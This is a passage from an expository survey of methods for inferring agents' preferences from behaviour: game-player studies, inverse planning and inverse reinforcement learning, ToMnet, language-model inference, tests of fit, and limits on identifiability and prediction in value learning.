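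Wrong labels make accuracy hard to interpret. Take a preference with two possible labels. If the classifier is right with probability *a*, the label is wrong with probability *e*, and the two kinds of error are independent, then:

agreement = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that is right 80% of the time would agree with them in only 68% of cases, and a perfect classifier would agree in 80%. But 68% agreement could also come from perfect labels and a classifier that is right 68% of the time. To tell these apart, researchers need an independent estimate of how reliable the labels are. They could ask players the same questions again a week later, although this would not catch a player who makes the same mistake twice.

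Unreliable labels can't explain all of Machado's results, though. AdaBoost's constant answers would be uninformative even if every volunteer had described their preferences perfectly.

### Training on people as well

Other researchers use people for both training and testing, so their models don't have to generalise from computer players to people. Yannakakis, Maragoudakis and Hallam (2009), in *Preference Learning for Cognitive Modeling*, asked 72 children aged eight to ten to play a game on a floor of pressure-sensitive tiles. Lights representing bugs appeared on the tiles, and the children stamped on them. Each child played two versions of the game for 90 seconds each, said which was more fun, and then played them again in the opposite order. The versions differed in how fast the bugs were and how widely they were spread.

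The best model was a small neural network that gave each game a "fun" score. The researchers knew which game each child preferred but not what the scores should be, so they trained the network with an evolutionary method. They started with 1,000 networks with random settings, favoured those that most often gave the preferred game the higher score, and combined and altered their settings to produce the next generation. The final network used four features: the child's average response time, the number of interactions, how much the pressure on the tiles varied, and how widely the bugs were spread.

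It predicted 82% of the children's choices in threefold cross-validation, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers describe the split as random and do not say that they kept each child's data together. Each child compared the same two versions twice, so one comparison could have been in the training set and the other in the test set. The researchers also used cross-validation scores to choose the four features, which tends to make the best score too high.

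The network scored 67% in a second experiment, with 18 new children. This is a better test of unseen people, but it also changed the task, because some comparisons included a deliberately boring game in which the children stamped on tiles that did not respond. The fall from 82% to 67% therefore can't be attributed to the new children alone. The researchers calculate that guessing would do this well only about 1.4% of the time, so something the network had learned probably carried over.

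They see differences between children as a basic limit on models that combine many people's data, because a game that excites one child may be too fast for another. They suggest sorting players into classes by playing style and giving each class its own model. Martínez, Hullett and Yannakakis, in *Extending neuro evolutionary preference learning*, tried a related idea on a 3D predator-prey game. They grouped players into types automatically and gave each player's type to the network as an extra input, which significantly improved its predictions of which games players preferred.

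#### Motivation in The Division

Melhart, Azadvar and colleagues (2019), in *Your Gameplay Says It All*, studied players of the commercial online shooter *Tom Clancy's The Division*. They combined records of play from 2016 to 2018 with a questionnaire that players answered in 2018. The questionnaire measured competence (a sense of mastery), autonomy (a sense of control), relatedness (a sense of connection with others) and presence (how immersed the player felt). After removing faulty records and outliers, they had data on 298 players.

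A support vector machine received the differences between two players' records and predicted which player had the higher questionnaire score. The researchers left out pairs with nearly equal scores, so guessing would again get 50%. They split the players into ten groups before forming any pairs, so the model was tested only on people it had not been trained on. However, the people in the test group played the same game and came from the same pool of volunteers as those in the training groups.

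Melhart and colleagues achieved an average accuracy of about 80% on unseen players. This is a better estimate for a new group of players than the 92% to 94% they highlight, which comes from the best of the ten test groups for each measure. Each group had only about 30 people, so some were bound to be easier to predict than others. Each group also contained hundreds of pairs, but every player appears in many of them, so the test is smaller than the number of pairs suggests.

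The study also bears on Spronck and den Teuling's suggestion that play style might be easier to predict than preferences. The program's average accuracy was 57% when it received only a player's style, classified as one of four types such as "Adventurer" or "Elite". Its accuracy was 79% when it received 26 detailed measurements of play instead, and adding the styles barely changed this. The four broad types evidently leave out most of what distinguishes one player's motivation from another's, at least in this game.

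These results are better than Machado's, but they don't prove that training on people caused the improvement. The games, features and questions were all different, and choosing the higher of two scores is easier than assigning an exact value. The records from The Division also cover months or years of play, so a program couldn't use them to adapt to a newcomer.

The labels don't quite measure preferences either. They come from a questionnaire about how competent or connected players felt, which depends partly on how well the game suited them. A player may badly want company and still score low on relatedness because she never found a group. People also use rating scales differently, so someone who rates everything highly will rank above a more reserved player with the same feelings. The children's study avoids this problem because each child compared two short games, but it only shows which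 one the child enjoyed more.

### Predicting a person's next choice

A much larger model, Centaur, predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 experiments, covering more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. They trained it on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%.

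Centaur was scored by the probability it gave to the choice each person actually made. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% (e^−0.44). Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, or 56%, and specialised psychological models scored 0.56, or 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments those models covered.

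Centaur wasn't trained on data from these participants, but its input included each person's earlier choices in the session, so it could adjust its predictions to the individual. This is legitimate real-time inference, since it uses no later information, but the score doesn't show how well Centaur predicts someone's choices without any earlier ones to go on. The specialised models used one set of parameters for everybody, so part of Centaur's advantage may come from this adjustment.

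Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on new experiments. It still did better than the specialised model when they replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a choice between two. It was less successful with artificial agents. In a study using four economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 35% for an artificial agent with matched statistics. Machado's classifiers had the opposite difficulty, in going from programs to people.

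Centaur outputs a probability for each possible choice, so it is what the Civilization IV research calls an action model. It does not estimate what a person wants. Many of the experiments also tell participants what to aim for, such as collecting as much treasure as possible, so participants may differ more in their methods than in their goals. Binz and colleagues largely leave individual differences to future work and hope to add information such as age and personality.

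They do show how Centaur can help researchers find a model with a readable number for each person. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler model did not. This led them to a formula that mixes two ways of weighing the ratings:

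weights = σ × (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (1, 1, 1, 1)

The first set of weights favours the most reliable expert, and the second counts every expert equally. The number *σ*, between 0 and 1, describes how far a person leans towards the first set. Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, and only the second and third like product B. A's score is 1 and B's is 2 − 1.25σ, so people tend to choose A if their *σ* is above 0.8 and B if it is lower.

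The formula fitted the data about as well as Centaur did, scoring 71.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a standard measure where lower is better. But *σ* describes how a person uses advice, not whether they want a cheap product or a durable one.

According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper on how to interpret such results, Centaur's developers take its success at reproducing behaviour as a sign that it resembles human cognition in some way. Even if they are right, that would not mean anyone can read a person's preferences from the model. A more direct test would be to observe someone in one experiment and predict their choices in another that offers the same kinds of reward. Centaur's tests don't do this, because each record covers one person's session in a single experiment. Even in a new experiment, Centaur is given the participant's earlier choices in that experiment, so its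 success doesn't show that it has learned anything about the person that would hold elsewhere.

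## Methods designed for agents not met before

The Civilization IV classifiers learned from six leaders which measurements went with which preferences, then applied the same rule to all other agents. Other methods are designed for new agents from the start. Inverse planning assumes in advance how goals lead to actions, so it needs no training agents. Machine theory of mind trains a network on many agents so that it learns how to model a new one from its behaviour. A statistical test can then check whether a proposed model of the new agent fits at all.

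### Working backwards from choices

Inverse planning starts with a list of goals the agent might have. For each goal, the program calculates how good every available action would be, then compares the results with what the agent did. Agents don't always take the best action, so the usual assumption is that they take better actions more often:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b, g))

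Here *Q(s, a, g)* is the value of action *a* in situation *s* for an agent with goal *g*, and the sum is over every available action *b*. β measures how reliably the agent picks higher-value actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high β it almost always chooses the action with the highest value.

Suppose Hatshepsut can build either a theatre or a barracks. If her goal is culture, the theatre is worth 1 and the barracks 0. If her goal is military, the values are reversed. With β = 2, the probability that she builds the theatre is e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 under the culture goal and 1/(e² + 1) = 0.12 under the military goal. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing her build a theatre raises the probability of culture to 88%. A second theatre would raise it to 98%, while a barracks instead would return it to 50%.

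Each decision counts as evidence only once, on the turn she makes it, but in rows of measurements the same theatre counts again on every later turn.

The inference depends heavily on the assumed β. An observer who assumed β = 5 would treat one choice of a theatre as 148 to 1 evidence that her goal is culture. But if her real β is 2, she picks the worse building 12% of the time, and one such mistake would leave the observer 99.3% sure of the wrong goal.

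The method extends to new agents because the formula supplies the link between preference and behaviour that a classifier has to learn from examples. A leader's preferences are no harder to infer when their combination is unfamiliar, provided that combination is on the list. But someone has to write the list and find a way to calculate the action values. Calculating them is difficult in Civilization IV, where the worth of a theatre depends on hundreds of later turns. A study could instead run the game's own AI from the same position with a culture value of 5 and again with 0, and record what each version does. Neither Civilization IV study tried this, and there is no equivalent program to run for a human player.

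Researchers call the process that turns goals into behaviour, including its errors and biases, the planner. If the observer assumes the wrong planner, the error carries over into the inferred preference. An ordinary planner would predict that a leader who favours science will trade technology with his neighbours. Tokugawa refuses to deal with them, so the observer would treat every refusal as evidence against his preference for science. A planner that included his isolationism would avoid this error, but the observer would have to know about his isolationism beforehand.

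#### Inverse reinforcement learning

There are often too many possible goals to list. Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches for a reward function, which represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each outcome or action. It looks for one that would make the observed behaviour the best available, or close to it.

Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that always picks action *a* over *b* and *c*. We can infer from its choices that it likes *a* best, but not whether it prefers *b* to *c*. Noisy choices are more informative. If the agent occasionally picks *b* or *c*, and *b* three times as often as *c*, then *b*'s value under the formula is higher than *c*'s by ln(3)/β, which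 is 0.55 when β is 2.

Their paper deals with agents that weigh several values in the moral sense, such as efficiency and sustainability, and differ in the weights they give them. The method has two stages:

1. Experts compare pairs of action sequences with respect to one value at a time, for example which of two journeys is more sustainable and by how much. A neural network learns from these comparisons how well each action serves that value.
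2. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates one agent's weights. The program starts with a guess, calculates the behaviour those weights would produce, and compares how often each action occurs in each situation with how often the agent takes it. It then adjusts the weights and repeats.

This division suits new agents because everyone shares the result of the first stage, so the program has only two or three weights to find for each newcomer. But the division assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by "sustainability".

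The researchers' example of two car routes shows why an observer can't work out an agent's weights from one choice. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. An agent that gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route −5.6 in total and the highway −5.4, so it takes the highway, which is slower but greener. This choice shows only that the agent's weight for efficiency is less than about 2.7 times its weight for sustainability, and an observer who concluded that it puts sustainability first would be wrong.

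In a simulation of firefighters who balanced professional caution against saving as many people as possible, the method recovered the weights of all six agents to within 0.002. The researchers generated the agents' noisy choices with the same kind of planner that the inference assumed, so the result shows that the method works when that assumption is correct, but not how well it would work for someone like Tokugawa.

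A simulation based on part of Shanghai's road network gave less clear results. One agent had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The estimated weights still reproduced the agent's routes exactly, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared randomly chosen pairs of routes, the true and estimated weights gave the same ranking in 95% of cases. The error would matter most if the city opened a road that saved fuel but not time.

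It is also hard to tell from the two simulations how much behaviour the method needs to observe, because the researchers gave the program each agent's complete policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. A real observer would have only a limited number of recorded journeys. The researchers have not yet tested the method on real data about sequences of decisions.

### Learning from a population of agents

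Psychologists call the ability to represent what others want, believe and intend "theory of mind". In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to do something similar without telling it how goals produce actions. They contrast this approach with inverse reinforcement learning and other methods that rely on a hand-designed planner.

In each training round, ToMnet receives records of one agent's past episodes and predicts what that agent will do in a new one. The agent may change between rounds, and the network is never given the agent's identity, so it can predict well only by using what the past episodes reveal. This is called meta-learning because the network learns how to learn about an agent.

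ToMnet has three parts. The character net turns each past episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together to form a summary of the agent. The mental state net does the same for what has happened so far in the current episode. The prediction net combines both summaries with the current situation and predicts the agent's next move, which object it will eventually take, and which squares it will visit.

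All the experiments took place in mazes on an 11 × 11 grid. In the simplest, each agent had fixed probabilities for five possible actions. Some populations had agents that nearly always made the same move, and others had agents that varied their moves. After a new agent moves left once, the probability under Bayes' rule that it will move left again is 96% if it comes from the most predictable population and 25% if it comes from the most varied one. ToMnet learned to approximate these probabilities. It did worse on agents from a population other than the one it had trained on, but training on a mixture of two populations allowed it to handle both.

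The researchers then used agents that planned their way to one of four objects. In one version, a fifth of the agents were penalised so heavily for each step that they generally took the nearest object. If an agent had gone out of its way for a distant orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in the maze. If the agent had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet predicted that it would again take whatever was close. A classifier that counted only the objects collected would not distinguish an agent that preferred green from one that avoided long walks.

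#### Predictions for held-out agents

The most relevant test used agents that were neural networks. Some could not see the maze, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. Each preferred one of four objects. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and held out another 120 for testing.

ToMnet's average negative log-likelihood for the next move was 0.72 on new episodes by the training agents and 0.73 on episodes by the held-out agents. Both figures correspond to a typical probability of a little under 50% for the agent's actual move. A version with no information about the agent's past scored 1.14 and 1.12, or about 32%. ToMnet's advantage over this version was almost as large for unseen agents as for known ones. None of the Civilization IV classifiers generalised nearly as well to unseen agents.

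The researchers also checked that ToMnet's predictions depended partly on its summary of the agent. When they swapped the summaries, so that ToMnet predicted one held-out agent's moves from another's past, the score worsened to 1.69, slightly worse than the 1.61 it would have scored by giving all five moves equal probability.

The held-out agents were new individuals of the same kinds as the training agents, with the same three kinds of eyesight and memory and the same four favourite objects. The 120 held-out agents were also less varied than 120 separately trained agents would be, because the researchers made four agents from each of 30 trained networks by switching the objects in its input. Selection reduced the variety further, since the researchers kept only the 20 best of every 33 networks they trained for each type. An equivalent test in Civilization IV would use new leaders whose preferences,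 war numbers and special-purpose code all resembled those of some training leader, which rules out Washington.

ToMnet did not guess an agent's preference when the agent's behaviour gave no evidence of it. A blind agent has a favourite object, but it can't see where the object is, so its route doesn't reveal which one it likes. In a version that recorded uncertainty in the summary, Rabinowitz and colleagues found that the part representing the favourite object stayed at its starting value for blind agents. The summary therefore treated every object as equally possible, whereas the 2010 classifier confidently labelled unfamiliar agents.

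Another experiment separated what an agent wants from what it knows. Objects sometimes switched places while the agent was too far away to see. An agent acting on old information may walk back to where its favourite object used to be, which can look like a loss of interest in that object. ToMnet received the whole maze, including the changes the agent missed, and still predicted that the agent would return to the old spot. The prediction held for held-out agents, and even when no objects had switched places during the model's training.

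ToMnet is trained to predict behaviour, so it may represent preferences in a form people can't read. In the simple experiments, its summaries of agents with the same favourite object were similar. With the neural-network agents, the researchers found no visible structure in the summaries until they limited how much information each could carry. Even then, they could tell which region stood for "prefers the pink object" only because they already knew the agents' preferences. Using such a network on Civilization IV leaders would still require matching the summaries to the numbers in the game's files.

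It would also need far more data than the 240 logs in the Tilburg training set. ToMnet trained on two million batches of 16 examples each. However, Civilization IV's leaders are easy to edit and the computer can play against itself continuously, so the game is one of the few complicated settings where researchers could produce a large population of agents with known preferences.

#### ToMnet's successors

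Later networks kept the basic design but changed what it represents. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes ToMnet+, which infers from past episodes whom an agent is close to, and uses this to predict whom the agent will turn to for support. Another successor, Trait-ToM, replaces the summary with "fast weights", network settings that change with the agent.

*ToMCAT* (2025) applies the idea to teammates and averages the lists of numbers from past episodes, whereas ToMnet adds them. Averaging lets the network handle a varying number of episodes without the summary's values growing. But ten identical episodes have the same average as one, so the summary no longer indicates how much evidence it rests on, which would be useful to an observer meeting a new agent.

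### Preferences in words

A language model has learned a lot about people from text, so it may be able to guess a stranger's preferences without training on a special population of agents. In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) found that earlier methods of this kind often produced vague, generic descriptions of preferences. Their method aims for more precise descriptions.

The program first attempts the user's task with the preferences inferred so far, starting from none. If its attempt differs from what the user did, the language model revises the list of preferences to explain the difference, and the program tries again, up to three times. This resembles the loop in inverse reinforcement learning, with sentences in place of numerical weights. The language model also splits compound preferences, such as "write hypothetically, with emojis", so that it can drop one part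 and keep the other.

Finally, it scores each preference against several of the user's examples, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly confirms). It normally removes any preference with an average score below 0.25. Such a check might have removed JRip's rule about exactly 20 turns of war, but it can also remove real preferences that rarely show up in the examples. If one example somewhat confirms a preference and four are neutral, the average is 0.2, which is below the cutoff.

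The researchers tested the method with five examples per user. In one task, simulated users crossed a small grid and collected objects. Each user liked one colour and one shape and disliked one of each. Users also picked up objects they didn't care about that lay on their way, so a single pickup was weak evidence of a preference. The method did 66.2% better than behavioural cloning, which copies the user's actions without inferring any preferences. In a writing task, it did 41.0% better than CIPHER, an earlier language-model method that infers preferences in one step.

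GPT-4o, the language model that did most of the inferring, also played the users in the writing task. A model may recognise a style preference more easily in text it produced itself, so the 41% could overstate how well the method would work with human strangers. Generic answers also remained a problem. The summary of *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, a later paper listed on Apple's research site in 2025, describes the same problem in existing methods.

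### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

Inverse planning spreads its probability over the goals on the list, even when the agent has none of them. If an agent choosing at random builds 12 theatres and 8 barracks, then with β = 2 and the values used earlier, the odds of culture over military are e^(2 × 4), or about 2,981 to 1, which gives culture a probability of 99.97%. Yet culture is still a bad explanation, because an agent pursuing it would build theatres about 88% of the time, and would build 12 or fewer out of 20 only about once in 740 tries.

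Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, designed a test for this. It takes one hypothesis about an agent's behaviour and asks whether the agent could plausibly be acting on it. The hypothesis must give a probability for every possible action at each step. The test then scores the actions the agent took. One of their three scores divides the predicted probability of the action taken by that of the most likely action. Applied to a five-step example from their paper, it gives:

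| Step | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.50 |

The average is 0.47, but we would expect about 0.81 if the hypothesis were true. To check whether chance could easily produce such a difference, the program generates many sequences of actions from the hypothesis and measures how much their scores vary. It rejects the hypothesis if the agent's score would be too unusual under the hypothesis. The experiments use a threshold of 1%.

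The first experiments tested the method on agents whose action probabilities varied randomly from step to step. They comprised 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. With suitable scores, the test often made the right decision at close to 100% of steps, even with 20 possible actions. It did badly on wrong hypotheses when it used only the overall frequency of each action, because all these agents used every action about equally often over a long period.

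Agents that reacted to the other player were harder to test. The test usually accepted correct hypotheses but was inconsistent in rejecting wrong ones. Some agents followed decision trees whose branches depended on the other player's earlier moves. If those moves never led to a certain branch, two agents that differed only in that branch behaved identically, so no analysis of their recorded behaviour could distinguish them. When the other player moved at random, the game reached more branches and the test's accuracy improved significantly. Accuracy remained fairly low for agents controlled by neural networks, partly because two different networks can have almost the same action probabilities.

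The same problem with untested situations arises in Civilization IV. A peaceful leader and one who fights ferociously when attacked may look alike if nobody threatens them. A player would have to provoke them to tell them apart, but Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test only analyses the actions that happen to occur.

A rejection also doesn't show which part of a hypothesis is wrong. "Tokugawa favours science and trades whenever this speeds up his research" should be rejected even though its first half is true. A wrong hypothesis can pass the test if it predicts the same behaviour as the true one. The Shanghai agent's estimated weights lead to the same routes as its true weights, so both would pass.

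### What the methods need from a new agent

| Method | What it assumes about the new agent | How much of its behaviour it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning | It chooses in the way the planner describes, and the available goals or reward terms include what it wants | A few choices can be enough if the goals recommend different actions |
| ToMnet | It resembles agents in the training population | One to five past episodes in the main tests, after training on many other agents |
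| Language-model inference | Its preferences can be put into words and show up repeatedly | Five examples per user in the tests |
| Test of fit | Its action probabilities depend on things the observer knows | Enough to reach situations where a wrong hypothesis predicts something different; the experiments ran for 10,000 steps |

Methods that need little behaviour from a new agent rely on other information. Inverse planning uses an assumption about how agents choose, ToMnet uses the behaviour of other agents, and the language model uses text. Each is therefore likely to be wrong about an agent that does not match that information. The test of fit makes the weakest assumption and can take the longest, but it can show that another method's answer is unreliable. It would work directly with inverse planning or ToMnet, since both give probabilities for actions. The 2010 classifier gives only labels,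 so someone would first have to specify how a leader with those labels should play.

Albrecht and Stone distinguish methods that assume an agent's behaviour is fixed from those that allow it to change, and note that early methods mostly assumed it was fixed. The simple form of inverse planning makes the same assumption. If a player builds ten theatres and then, after an invasion, ten barracks, the evidence cancels out and leaves culture and military at 50% each, even though the player had a clear preference at every point. Giving older choices less weight would help the program detect the change, but would leave it with less evidence about players whose preferences stay the same.

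## What behaviour cannot settle, and what this means for value learning

Inferring preferences can fail because the training agents are too few or badly chosen, as in the 2010 study. A researcher could fix that by editing the leaders' files and running more games. The inference can also fail because the behaviour fits several preferences equally well, and then more observation of the same kind will not help.

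Suppose a programmer multiplied every flavour in Civilization IV by −1 and rewrote the code so that leaders favoured whatever had the lowest number. Hatshepsut's culture value would now be −5, but she would build the same theatres on the same turns, and the logs would be identical. No classifier could tell from the logs which version of the game produced them. The game's files would show which version it was, but people have no equivalent files that we could read to learn their preferences.

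### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, *p(R) = π*, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. They assume the observer knows the whole policy, so a shortage of data can't be the problem.

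Take a single decision, in which Hatshepsut can build a theatre or a barracks and always builds the theatre. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for theatre | Reward for barracks | What she builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | theatre |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | theatre |
| Fixed habit: builds a theatre whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | theatre |

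To help her, a machine should build theatres if the rational pair is correct and barracks if the anti-rational pair is correct. If the third pair is correct and she acts from habit, it makes no difference what the machine builds.

Watching her make other decisions doesn't show which pair is correct, because all three can be extended to cover them. The rational pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational pair reverses the signs of those rewards, and the habit pair lists her actions. Any reward function fits any policy if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

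The machine can't avoid the risk by hedging either. Always building theatres loses a full point if the anti-rational pair is correct, and always building barracks loses a full point if the rational pair is correct. Tossing a coin loses half a point on average in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever the machine does, it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy would under some reward function.

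#### Why simplicity does not help

The natural objection is that the anti-rational pair is absurdly contrived, and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits the policy also generates it, since applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy.
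2. The pairs in the table can all be built from the policy with a few extra instructions, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does". They are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.
3. Any pair, including the true one, has a mirror image in which the reward function has the opposite sign and the planner reverses the sign again. This adds only a few symbols, so *R* and −*R* are about equally simple.

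The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. The argument therefore applies only to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think the true pair for a human is more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how far each decision departs from what the person wants. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such details. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, but people from different cultures disagree about that, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument.

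This last part is a conjecture supported by examples. Even if it is wrong, the third step still holds, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

The rational pair is the most tempting of the three, but a machine that maximised the pair's reward would copy Hatshepsut's mistakes. The reward function gives 1 to everything she does, so if she sometimes panics and builds barracks she will never need, it counts the barracks as something she wanted.

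### Different rewards behind the same choices

Even an observer who knows the planner can't always recover the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which reward functions remain indistinguishable when the observer has unlimited data. An agent that follows the formula used in inverse planning usually but not always takes the better action, and two kinds of change to its reward leave its policy the same.

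One is called potential shaping. It attaches an arbitrary number Φ to each situation and changes the reward for moving from situation *s* to situation *s′*:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose Hatshepsut gets 0 for building a theatre and 10 for then building a cathedral, after which the game ends. With γ = 0.9, the plan is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Let Φ be 5 once the theatre is standing and 0 otherwise. She then gets 4.5 for the theatre and 5 for the cathedral, so the plan is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before. If she stops after the theatre, the 4.5 is cancelled by a penalty of 5 on the next move, which is discounted to 4.5. Potential shaping is harmless for most purposes because it never changes which plan is best, even under different rules.

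The other change, called S′-redistribution, is more troublesome. It moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose Alexander can end the game with a battle that he has a 50% chance of winning. If he gets 10 for winning and −10 for losing, the battle is worth 0 to him on average. It is also worth 0 if he gets −10 for winning and 10 for losing, so he will choose to fight just as often.

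Then a patch changes the combat rules, and the same army wins 90% of the time. The battle is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the Alexander who wants to win and −8 to the one who wants to lose. An observer who had watched a thousand battles under the old rules would not know which value to expect.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If the new rules change how likely an action's possible results are, then for any value you choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that value under the new rules. The proof assumes that rewards depend on how an action turns out. If they depend only on the situation and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

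Observing the agent under both sets of rules would also remove the ambiguity about the battle, but observing it in any number of environments would not rule out the anti-rational planner. A machine often does not need the exact reward function. If it only has to choose well for Alexander under the old rules, it can use either reward, because both recommend the same actions.

Noisy answers to questions, like noisy choices, reveal more about preferences than consistent ones. If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, and we know how their errors depend on the difference in value between the options, we can estimate roughly how much better A is for them. If they choose A every time, we learn only that they prefer it.

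Unlike watching, asking questions can separate things that always occur together in behaviour. Asking Alexander whether he would rather win or lose the battle shows which he prefers without a patch. Under the assumed error formula, comparisons between all possible fragments of play would determine the reward for everything that can happen in the game. But an anti-rational Alexander would answer wrongly, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies to answers.

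### Assuming the wrong planner

In practice the observer's planner is never quite right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate say it is well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they add that nobody will ever have an error-free model of human behaviour, and ask whether a small error in the planner causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

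Some kinds of error do more harm than others. The number β measures how reliably an agent picks the better action. If the observer has the wrong β, then in simple choices the error scales all the inferred differences in value by the same factor, so their order stays correct.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can do more damage. Suppose a player can take 1 unit of gold now or start a monument that will be finished in ten turns. She values the finished monument at 2 but discounts it by 10% for each turn of waiting, so it is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 to her today, and she takes the gold. An observer who assumes a discount of only 1% per turn would use 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 and conclude that she values the finished monument at less than 1 / 0.90 = 1.11. Seeing her make the same choice a hundred times would make the observer more confident in this wrong estimate.

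Systematic mistakes cause the same trouble. Noisy-choice models treat errors as random, so a mistake that someone makes every time looks like a preference. Some researchers therefore add specific biases, such as impatience or short-sighted planning, to the planner and infer them together with the preferences, but this helps only with the biases they include.

### Predicting decisions in a changed environment

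An observer may not need an agent's exact preferences to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far such predictions can go for an AI system that moves to a new environment. Their assumptions are generous:

- The agent acts as if it has a model of how the world works, and chooses whatever that model says will give the highest average utility.
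- Its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment. The researchers call such an agent "grounded".
- The observer sees the circumstances, the decisions and the utility that resulted.

The agent's goal is therefore known, and only its beliefs about the new environment are hidden. In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. There are five equally common types of patient:

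| Type | Blood pressure already at the target | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | fails | works |
| 2 | no | fails | works |
| 3 | no | works | fails |
| 4 | yes | works | works |
| 5 | no | fails | fails |

Drug B works for 60% of patients and drug A for 40%, so the AI prescribes B. Now all the patients start taking another drug that brings their blood pressure to the target. Will the AI still prescribe B?

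For types 1 and 4, nothing has changed. B works for both and A for only one, which gives B a lead of 20 percentage points in the whole population. The AI has never seen the other 60% of patients in their current condition, so it may believe anything about how the treatments will work for them. It could expect these patients to raise or lower B's total lead by up to 60 points, which would put that lead anywhere between −40 and +80 points.

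Because this range includes both positive and negative numbers, we can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that the AI might have and that both fit the original data perfectly. In one, A works for 20% of patients on the second drug and B for 80%. In the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%.

In a simple case like this one, an observer can rule out A only if B's known lead is larger than the share of patients whose situation changes. If 90% of patients had already been at the target and they had still given B a 20-point lead, B's overall lead would be between 10 and 30 points, and the AI would certainly choose B.

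The range becomes wider as the assumptions become more realistic:

| What the observer can assume | Possible lead of B over A, in points |
|---|---|
| The AI's model fits the original data exactly | −40 to +80 |
| The model may be wrong by up to 10 points | −55 to +88 |
| The AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the official measure shows success | −64 to +82 |
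| The AI's idea of health may have nothing to do with the official measure | −100 to +100 |

In the last row, the behaviour gives no information about which treatment the AI will choose. The same is true if the AI knows that the environment has changed but not how. Data from several environments narrow the possibilities, as does knowing what causes what.

These limits apply even when the observer can measure the agent's goal. Someone trying to infer preferences doesn't know the goal, so predicting behaviour in new environments is at least as hard for them. But the ranges describe what is possible, not what is likely. A doctor who knew something about blood pressure would probably have a good idea of which treatment a competent AI would choose.

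### What an agent's training adds

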